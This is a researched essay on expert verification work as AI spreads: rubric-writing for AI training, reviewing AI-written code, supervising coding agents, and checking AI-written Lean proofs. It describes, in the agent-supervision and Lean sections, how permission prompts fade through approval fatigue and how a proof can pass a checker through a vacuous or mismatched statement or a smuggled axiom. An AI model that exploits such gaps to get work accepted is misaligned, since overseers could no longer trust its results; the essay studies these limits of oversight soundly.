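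These advertised rates don't show how many hours anyone gets. Moneywise cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $470 a week each. A mathematician earning $90 an hour, the median rate advertised to US residents for mathematics and science, would make that in just over five hours. The estimate is rough because the two Mercor figures may come from different months. Individual earnings also vary widely. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

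### Cancelled projects and lower pay

One of the workers Dzieza interviewed, whom he calls Katya, had moved from journalism into content marketing, but AI had automated much of that work. On her first Mercor project, she and several hundred others wrote sample user requests, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

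A later project was almost the same, but she also had to find requests the model couldn't handle, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to had seen requirements grow while time limits and pay shrank. Mercor removed people who couldn't keep up and recruited others.

A shorter time limit lowers the price of a task even if the hourly rate stays the same. One retail specialist's limit fell from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. At $50 an hour, the client's cost would fall from $400 to $175. Some workers turned off the timing software and finished their tasks unpaid. At the same $50 rate, someone who works five hours but records three and a half effectively earns $35 an hour.

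This kind of pressure can also make the work less useful to clients. The retail specialist began asking chatbots how to write a request they couldn't handle, although every data company forbids workers to use AI. Clients pay for human judgment because training a model on its own output can make it worse, but they can't easily tell whether a person did the thinking. Buyers of post-edited translations have much the same problem.

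A study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, which Futurism describes, found that about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the past year. This is broader evidence of hardship than interviews with journalists, because people who agree to those may have had worse experiences than most. For some, the work was still the best available. A recent PhD graduate who applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour had been earning far less as a cashier and substitute teacher.

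Flash programmers kept their hourly rate as demand fell because they could move to other programming work, but many of Mercor's workers took the work because they had no better option. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, had over 16% fewer postings in August 2025 than a year earlier, and each posting drew 26% more applications. When that many educated people need work, a platform can lower its rates and still fill its projects, at least in fields without a shortage of experts.

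### How rubric grading works

A rubric is a written list of criteria, with points, for scoring an answer. Suppose an AI company wants its model to write better tax memos. It hires a tax adviser, who uses the case of the client who lived in her house, rented it out and then sold it. The adviser writes three criteria:

- The memo explains that the profit corresponding to past depreciation is taxable even if the rest is exempt (5 points).
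- It checks whether the client lived in the house for at least two of the five years before the sale (3 points).
- It lists the records she needs to send (2 points).

A memo that explains the depreciation rule and lists the records, but never checks how long she lived there, scores 5 + 2 = 7 out of 10.

The points matter as much as the criteria. A memo that wrongly calls the whole profit exempt can still score 5 by meeting the other two criteria. If the adviser thinks such a memo is worthless, she should give the depreciation rule more weight or make it a condition for scoring any points. Otherwise the company will reward its model for a memo that could cost the client a penalty.

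Once the rubric exists, a model grader, an AI model that scores other models' output, can apply it. Checking whether the memo contains a particular statement is much easier than writing the rubric, which requires knowledge of tax law. During training, the company has its model write many memos on the same case and adjusts the model so that high-scoring memos become more likely.

Workers in this market also write ideal answers and explain step by step how they reached them. Dzieza describes teams of consultants, lawyers or bankers who invent a company and create a hundred or more emails, meeting minutes and forecasts for it. One invented company was a mining firm deciding whether to go into data centres. A second team then uses the material to set tasks that the model fails, and writes rubrics for those tasks.

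### What happens to the expert's time

If the tax adviser charges $150 an hour and spends four hours on the case, the rubric costs $600. If a model grader applies it to 10,000 memos, her time costs 6 cents a memo, plus the cost of running the grader. If she graded the memos herself at six minutes each, the work would take 1,000 hours and cost $150,000.

She still earns $600 whether the company uses the rubric once or 10,000 times. More memos on the same case bring her no more work. Demand for her time depends on how many new cases the company wants described and how long each takes.

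Cases can take longer to write as models improve. Companies often want only tasks that their current model fails, which Mercor's workers call "stumpers". Suppose the adviser needs half an hour to invent a case and try it on the model. If the model fails half the time, she needs two attempts on average, so finding a usable case takes an hour. If it fails one time in 20, she needs 20 attempts, or ten hours. Writing the rubric takes another four hours either way, so the cost of a case rises from $750 to $2,100. The company needs her knowledge more than before, because ordinary cases no longer expose the model's mistakes. But at some price the company will decide that the model is good enough at tax.

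The amount of work left for experts to describe is uncertain. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to a US government list of 18,797 work tasks. Only 924 of the tasks matched at least five benchmark questions, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Lawyers' tasks have plenty of coverage, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have hardly any. Mercor acknowledges that using a short list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is. The company also sells the work that would fill the gaps.

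Even if the map is accurate, the uncovered tasks may not provide decades of work. Writing five rubrics for each of the 17,873 uncovered tasks, at $600 per rubric, would cost about $54 million, which Mercor pays out in less than a month. Writing a thousand per task would cost almost $11 billion, or nearly 15 years of Mercor's payments. How long the work lasts therefore depends mostly on how many examples a model needs before it can handle cases that nobody has written rubrics for.

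### How closely graders match experts

AI models grade answers best when an expert has already broken the judgment into specific criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, uses rubrics written by physicians. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians at deciding whether an answer met a criterion, and the model did better than the average physician in five of the seven areas tested.

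Professionals from 44 occupations make a broader judgment in GDPval, another OpenAI test from 2025. They compare pieces of work, such as legal briefs or engineering plans, and choose the better one. An AI grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader therefore predicted one expert's opinion nearly as well as a second expert would have, though neither was very reliable.

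Research proposals are even harder to grade, since nobody knows in advance which ones will lead to something useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They began with 93 proposals by human researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have motivated them. They then gave the model 45 questions, some inferred this way and some they wrote themselves, and it produced 135 new proposals.

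Ten safety researchers, with six months' to four years' experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers' initial preferences between proposals matched only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, when counting only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about.

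Recordings of the discussions help explain why experts disagreed. In 17% of cases, one expert had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix these problems. It is less likely to settle different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize (23%), or disagreements about how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty (21%).

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and no proposal appeared in more than ten pairs. To estimate how well a human would do, they used scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first one. Those scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

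The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. None of the other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks, did clearly better than guessing. The lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score five points above or below 50%, so small differences between models mean little. But the results suggest that judgment of research doesn't improve automatically as models get better at other work.

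Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Skill at prompting can therefore make a model a better checker, though 18 pairs are too few to measure by how much.

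A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that the test gave researchers enough resources to form a considered opinion. In the first round, they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. The 77% also comes from unusually clear cases, because Baig and colleagues removed the pairs on which the first researcher was unsure or saw little difference. On an ordinary pair, a second expert working alone might do little better than chance. A model whose judgments differ from the researchers' isn't necessarily wrong, because nobody carried out the proposed research.

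A company has less need for an expert's opinion when it can check an answer against a result, for example by running a program. I therefore expect expert graders' work to be most secure where no such check exists. But that is also where they have the most trouble showing clients that their judgment is worth the price.

### A profession or a one-time purchase?

Brendan Foody of Mercor expects knowledge workers to spend less time repeating the same analysis and more time building the environments in which models learn to do it. On this view, grading is a lasting profession because the economy keeps producing new kinds of work. Longreads, summarizing Dzieza's feature, describes a system designed to extract the expertise of one whole profession after another. In such a system, the client buys a profession's knowledge once, the model retains it, and the experts have helped to replace themselves,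 a predicament known as the "codifier's curse".

For a single task, the second view is largely right. Once the tax adviser has written down the depreciation rule and the model has learned it, the company has no reason to pay her for it again. The cancelled projects and falling pay at Mercor are consistent with clients buying knowledge in batches, but a weak job market or a client switching suppliers could also explain them.

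But a rubric contains only what an expert can put into words. The models in *TASTE* had the same rubric as the researchers and still couldn't reproduce their preferences. Adding examples of the researchers' judgments helped some models but not others. The models often used the examples to predict which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning what makes a proposal good. Training on thousands of such judgments might work better, but *TASTE* didn't test that. Baig and colleagues expect that measuring models on this kind of research will still require human judgments.

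Stored knowledge also goes out of date. If Congress changes the tax rules for depreciation, a rubric based on the old rules will reward the wrong answer until somebody corrects it. Law, medicine and software change often enough to give experts some repeat work. But updating a rubric takes less time than writing one, and one good expert can do it for every user of the model.

I think grading work will last but will be a poor career for most graders. Companies will probably keep paying high rates to a small number of experts who can find a leading model's mistakes, but they will need different experts as the model masters one subject after another. These experts are paid more for their domain knowledge, which people acquire mostly by practising their profession. If a lawyer gives up her clients to grade full-time, the knowledge of cases that earned her $400 an hour will gradually go out of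 date.

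## Programmers who review AI-written code

As AI writes more of the code, companies are finding that they don't have enough people to review it. Programmers have an advantage over tax advisers and translators, because a computer can test a program by running it, but tests settle only part of what a reviewer has to decide.

### What a reviewer checks

A programmer on a team usually works on her own copy of the program. She records her changes in batches called commits, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review them. They can comment, ask for revisions or approve. Once they approve, the team merges the changes into the main program, which it packages from time to time as a release for users.

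The reviewer has to judge whether the code works, is secure, does what the customer wanted and is easy for other programmers to maintain. Suppose an online shop promises refunds on goods returned within 30 days of delivery, and an agent writes the code. The code passes two automated tests, allowing a return after 10 days and refusing one after 40. But it counts the days from the order instead of the delivery. It also lets any customer claim the refund on a stranger's order by changing the order number in the web address. And it contains its own copy of a date calculation used elsewhere in the program, so a programmer who later corrects one copy may forget the other.

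Tests can catch the first two problems, but only if somebody has thought to check for them. Testing can't reveal what the shop promised its customers, and clumsy code passes as easily as clear code. If the agent writes the tests too, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. Even a formal proof, which is stricter than ordinary tests because it covers every possible input, shows only that the code meets its written specification.

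Review also helps programmers understand one another's work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their opening comments were questions about the change, such as why the author had removed something.

### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

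AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers found a gain of about 1.5 times when they compared developers' output before and after they took up AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once, so the comparison can't show how much of it was due to AI. The company was also an unusually favourable setting because it didn't limit employees' use of AI tools.

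Total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The company coped mostly by handing reviews to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. With more to review, reviewers probably did not read everything as carefully as before, although some may have read a pull request closely and found nothing to comment on.

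Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by carefully reviewing fewer changes, not by reviewing faster.

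### Why reverts are a weak measure

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise with AI use, and fell slightly across the company. This is good evidence that quality didn't collapse, but it can't rule out a slower decline.

A team can revert a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and teams rarely revert code just because it is hard to maintain. They may also repair a faulty change instead of removing it. The number of faults can also grow while the share of changes reverted stays steady. If a team reverts 3 of 100 changes one month and 6 of 200 the next, the share is 3% both times, but users have encountered twice as many bad changes in the second month.

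By April 2026, AI use at this company had led to an estimated 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer, 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. Engineers may have finally had time to fix old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones; the records don't show which. He and colleagues found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix in that part of the code base than a new feature. But this check is coarse, because it doesn't show whether the fix concerned the same code, and it leaves out fixes by other developers.

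### More code, but fewer extra releases

A merged pull request still has to be released before customers can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone made 180% more commits and opened about 150% more pull requests, but published only 30% more releases.

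The explanation Demirer and colleagues give is that AI speeds up some stages of the work, while people still do the others, such as review, at the old pace. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human time. For a single stage, with code C and human effort H both starting at 1 and given equal weight, this implies:

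output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In an example that gives code and human effort equal weight, doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. Doubling both doubles output. The weights are invented, and the full model links several stages like this one, but the example shows why an hour of a reviewer's time could become more valuable as code becomes more plentiful.

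However, review may not be the main obstacle. The study doesn't measure how long reviews take, so some of the delay could come from deciding what to build. Releases also vary in size, from one correction to fifty new features, so users may have received more than 30% more software. In four large app marketplaces, total use of newly launched apps did not increase, even though most of the marketplaces had more new apps. Low demand may therefore be another obstacle, which faster review wouldn't remove.

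### What AI reviewers catch and miss

If AI could review code as well as people do, the shortage of reviewers would end. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, using 1,000 past changes to open-source programs. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people had reported the other half afterwards. Each AI reviewer received the program as it stood at the time, with no hint that it contained a bug, and got credit if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

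The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. Each change took it about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, had caught 47.7%. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes, from two very large private code bases at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source programs. To find the rest, a reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the program.

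The leading AI models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code, and some relied on what its author had written about it. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what it was supposed to do. The models also did worse on large changes and usability problems. People were better than AI at catching code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs.

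Yang and colleagues calculate that people and AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure depends on their choice of bugs, of which people caught 50% by design. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 points. The figure also holds only if people would review just as carefully with an AI review in front of them. In a controlled experiment that they cite, AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

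The results for each half are more useful. AI found almost two thirds of the bugs that had got past human reviewers, but missed a fifth of those that the reviewers had caught. AI and human reviewers together would therefore catch more of these bugs than either would alone.

The test doesn't count false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. AI made far more suggestions, so projects adopted roughly 14,500 from each group, but developers left about 73,000 AI suggestions unused, compared with about 11,000 from people. The data ends in November 2025, so the latest models may do better. Developers may also be more likely to ignore a correct suggestion when it comes from AI.

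Over 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or ways to improve the code. AI reviewers rarely asked why someone had made a change. A human reviewer who asks might discover that the shop counts its 30 days from delivery.

Most of the researchers who ran the bug test worked at Microsoft, which sells AI review tools, yet they recommend skipping human review only for small changes where a mistake would do little harm. For important changes, they want AI to add to human review and a person to make the final decision. At the company with the order to double output, AI had already replaced part of human review.

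### From approving each step to interrupting

Programmers also supervise agents while they work. Claude Code originally asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could turn these requests off and watch instead, stepping in when something looked wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

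Veterans may interrupt the agent more often because they work differently, rather than because they are better at spotting mistakes or judging when to trust it. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she lets it run, interrupting is her only way to stop it. Anthropic also acknowledges, in text reposted by The Greek Courier, that some users may simply be adjusting the settings to their taste.

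Requiring approval for every step doesn't necessarily make users careful either. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were dangerous. To test whether users are careful, researchers could plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and see which ones users refuse.

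Auto mode lets Claude work for long stretches without asking a person about each action. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but the company was evaluating its own product, and it is easy to match reviewers who approve nearly everything. Because auto mode is now the default, beginners start by giving the agent about as much freedom as earlier users tended to give it only with experience.

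The shift makes sense for steps that a programmer can easily undo, such as editing a file whose earlier versions she has kept. It looks more like complacency for steps she can't undo, such as deleting customers' records. The published figures combine both kinds of step, so they can't show which is more common.

### Does a supervisor need to know how to program?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, such as bookkeeping or programming. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

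A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. This supports Goedecke's view that users are effective because they know the subject, although most of the benefit came with intermediate knowledge rather than mastery. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, which raises the same doubt as its ratings in the Economic Index.

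The measure of success is also narrower than a code review, requiring evidence such as passing tests, saved changes or a satisfied user. An accountant can tell whether her new script balances the books correctly, but may not notice that it lets anyone on the office network read them. Her knowledge of accounting doesn't help her judge whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

### Learning to find errors

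Programmers have traditionally learned to find mistakes by making their own and fixing them. If AI writes the code, fewer people may learn to check it. The same concern arises in medicine.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

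The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The groups differed most on debugging questions, which asked them to find and explain errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them to debug. AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, and four of the 26 people without it did not.

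How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn from the start. The quiz came right after a short task, so it doesn't show what happens over years of work. It also tested knowledge of one library, some of which programmers can now look up with AI when they need it. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than this chat assistant did, because people using agents don't have to think through as many questions.

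The engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they were learning fewer programming languages, or learning them in less depth. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers said learning through AI was shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to write something or which library to use. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design.

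AI reviewers also struggle when a judgment depends on that kind of knowledge. To become good reviewers, junior programmers therefore have to learn much of it from senior colleagues, who have less time to teach if they each review twice as many pull requests.

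## Computer checking of mathematical proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It can establish that a claim holds in every case, which software tests can't do. Until recently only a small group of specialists could write such proofs, and they worked slowly, but in 2026 AI took over most of the writing.

Mathematicians wanted mechanical checking because checking by hand is slow and can fail. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians worked on it for two months before one asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Mathematicians also can't personally verify every result they rely on. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck".

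### How a proof assistant works

Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A new proof can cite any of them. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives this example of a Lean statement:

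`∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p`

In words, for every natural number p, if p is prime and greater than 2, then p is odd. Lean also needs a definition of "prime", such as this one:

`1 < p ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < p → ¬ k ∣ p`

A number p is prime if it is greater than 1 and no number between 1 and p divides it. To prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd, assume that p is a prime greater than 2 but isn't odd. Then 2 divides p. But 2 is between 1 and p, so by the definition it can't divide p. This is a contradiction, so p must be odd. A mathematician writing on paper might not bother to say that 2 is less than p, but Lean rejects a proof that lacks this step. The step is needed because the argument fails when p is 2.

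A small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, point out that this suits AI, because only the kernel has to be trustworthy. A sound kernel rejects a false step even if the proof's author is careless or dishonest.

Kernels can have bugs, though, and in 2026 AI became very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean began to ship with four additional kernels after two rounds of repairs in August. A bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved its checking method consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November, mathematicians used con-leche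 to check it. Breitner, who supervised Claude's work on con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless somebody had asked it to.

### What AI formalized in 2026

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a proof assistant can check it. The table compares a well-known human project with two from 2026:

| Theorem | Who wrote the formal proof | Time | Lines of code |
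|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | About 20 work-years | 500,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of Claude agents | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project in 2024 to formalize a proof, and people expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude formalized a proof in 11 days in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. However, Claude built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project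 and another human project.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors to Axiom's version. If all 31 had worked on each of the 24 days, they would have spent 744 person-days, or about three work-years of 250 days each. This excludes the time spent building the AI system, but is far less than the Kepler project needed for a much shorter proof.

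Line counts exaggerate the difference in output because AI writes long-winded proofs. Hales mentions an AI formalization of another theorem that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

The classification project also found errors that human readers had missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, besides many misprints and other minor errors. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the published proof was wrong, although the theorem is true.

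On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of new results by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but these three did not. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step if anyone had formalized it.

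### A true theorem about nothing

A kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, so it can't detect that the statement differs from what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone defining "prime" types `k ≤ p` instead of `k < p`:

`1 < p ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k ≤ p → ¬ k ∣ p`

The numbers that must not divide p now include p itself. Every number divides itself, so no number counts as prime. The kernel will still accept a proof that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but the theorem is now true only because there are no primes. For the same reason, the kernel would also accept a proof that every prime greater than 2 is even.

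If a formal definition of "prime" mistakenly excluded 7, anyone who tried to prove that 7 is prime would discover the mistake, because the proof would fail. Errors that make a statement false tend to be discovered this way, but an error that makes a statement too easy to prove can stay hidden because the proof succeeds.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog where Buzzard writes about Lean, gives an example of the first kind:

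`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false, so nobody could prove it. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The post sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them as whether the code states what its author claims it does, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it. The axioms matter because an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Given enough computing power, software can answer all but the first question. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Claude's 13 million lines, so he had to borrow a machine with 96 cores.

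Comparing the statements can reveal large differences. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results. According to Xena, nobody had yet systematically checked the whole release this way, though there was no reason to expect failures.

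The written proof can also differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. The result can be correct even if the written argument isn't, but a mathematician who wants to reuse an idea from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

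### Who reads the statements

People make mistakes in formal statements too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team formalized 50 theorems from a leading journal and reviewed the results by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. By October 2026, contributors to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections to its statements, or about one for every seven.

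AI makes similar errors. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of AI formalizations in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly failed to finish a proof and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or a definition was wrong. A human expert can trace such a failure to a missing condition in the definition.

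A reader only has to check the final statement and the definitions it depends on, not every line. Even if an intermediate theorem doesn't mean what its author intended, the kernel still rejects any false step in the proof of the final theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the final statement is one line built on elementary definitions, and software confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, which human experts check carefully.

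The classification is harder, because its statement has to define all the groups on the list. According to Xena, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, most of them in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and a proof that the list is complete would fail. The proof is weaker protection against a definition that is too loose, because extra groups on the list make completeness easier to prove.

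Perhaps few people can check those definitions, or perhaps nobody has had enough reason to spend weeks on them. Checking them requires someone who reads Lean and knows the sporadic groups, and both skills are uncommon.

### From a rare skill to a subscription

Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* recounts that few mathematicians used Lean a decade ago. Mathlib, which dates from 2017, has had just over 700 contributors. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that even experts found writing computer-checked proofs slow and error-prone. Its author was surprised by how well an AI agent did this, but still had to act as the agent's project manager.

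By November 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify her own results. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize a well-known theorem about sums of three primes. AI systems have written formal proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements.

Specialists in formal proof spent years learning a skill that software can now perform, so any premium for that skill alone is unlikely to last. The ability to read formal statements should stay scarce for longer, because it requires domain knowledge as well as knowledge of Lean. But AI is helping there too, and in the *Annals* project it caught errors that human reviewers had missed. It still can't determine the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence if its author never made that clear.

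A proof assistant's kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth knowing. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish a formalization that a team of mathematicians was already working on. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team found the code more trouble to clean up than it was worth, so they threw it away and wrote their own, still with plenty of help from AI. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so the formal version was valuable only if other mathematicians could build on it.

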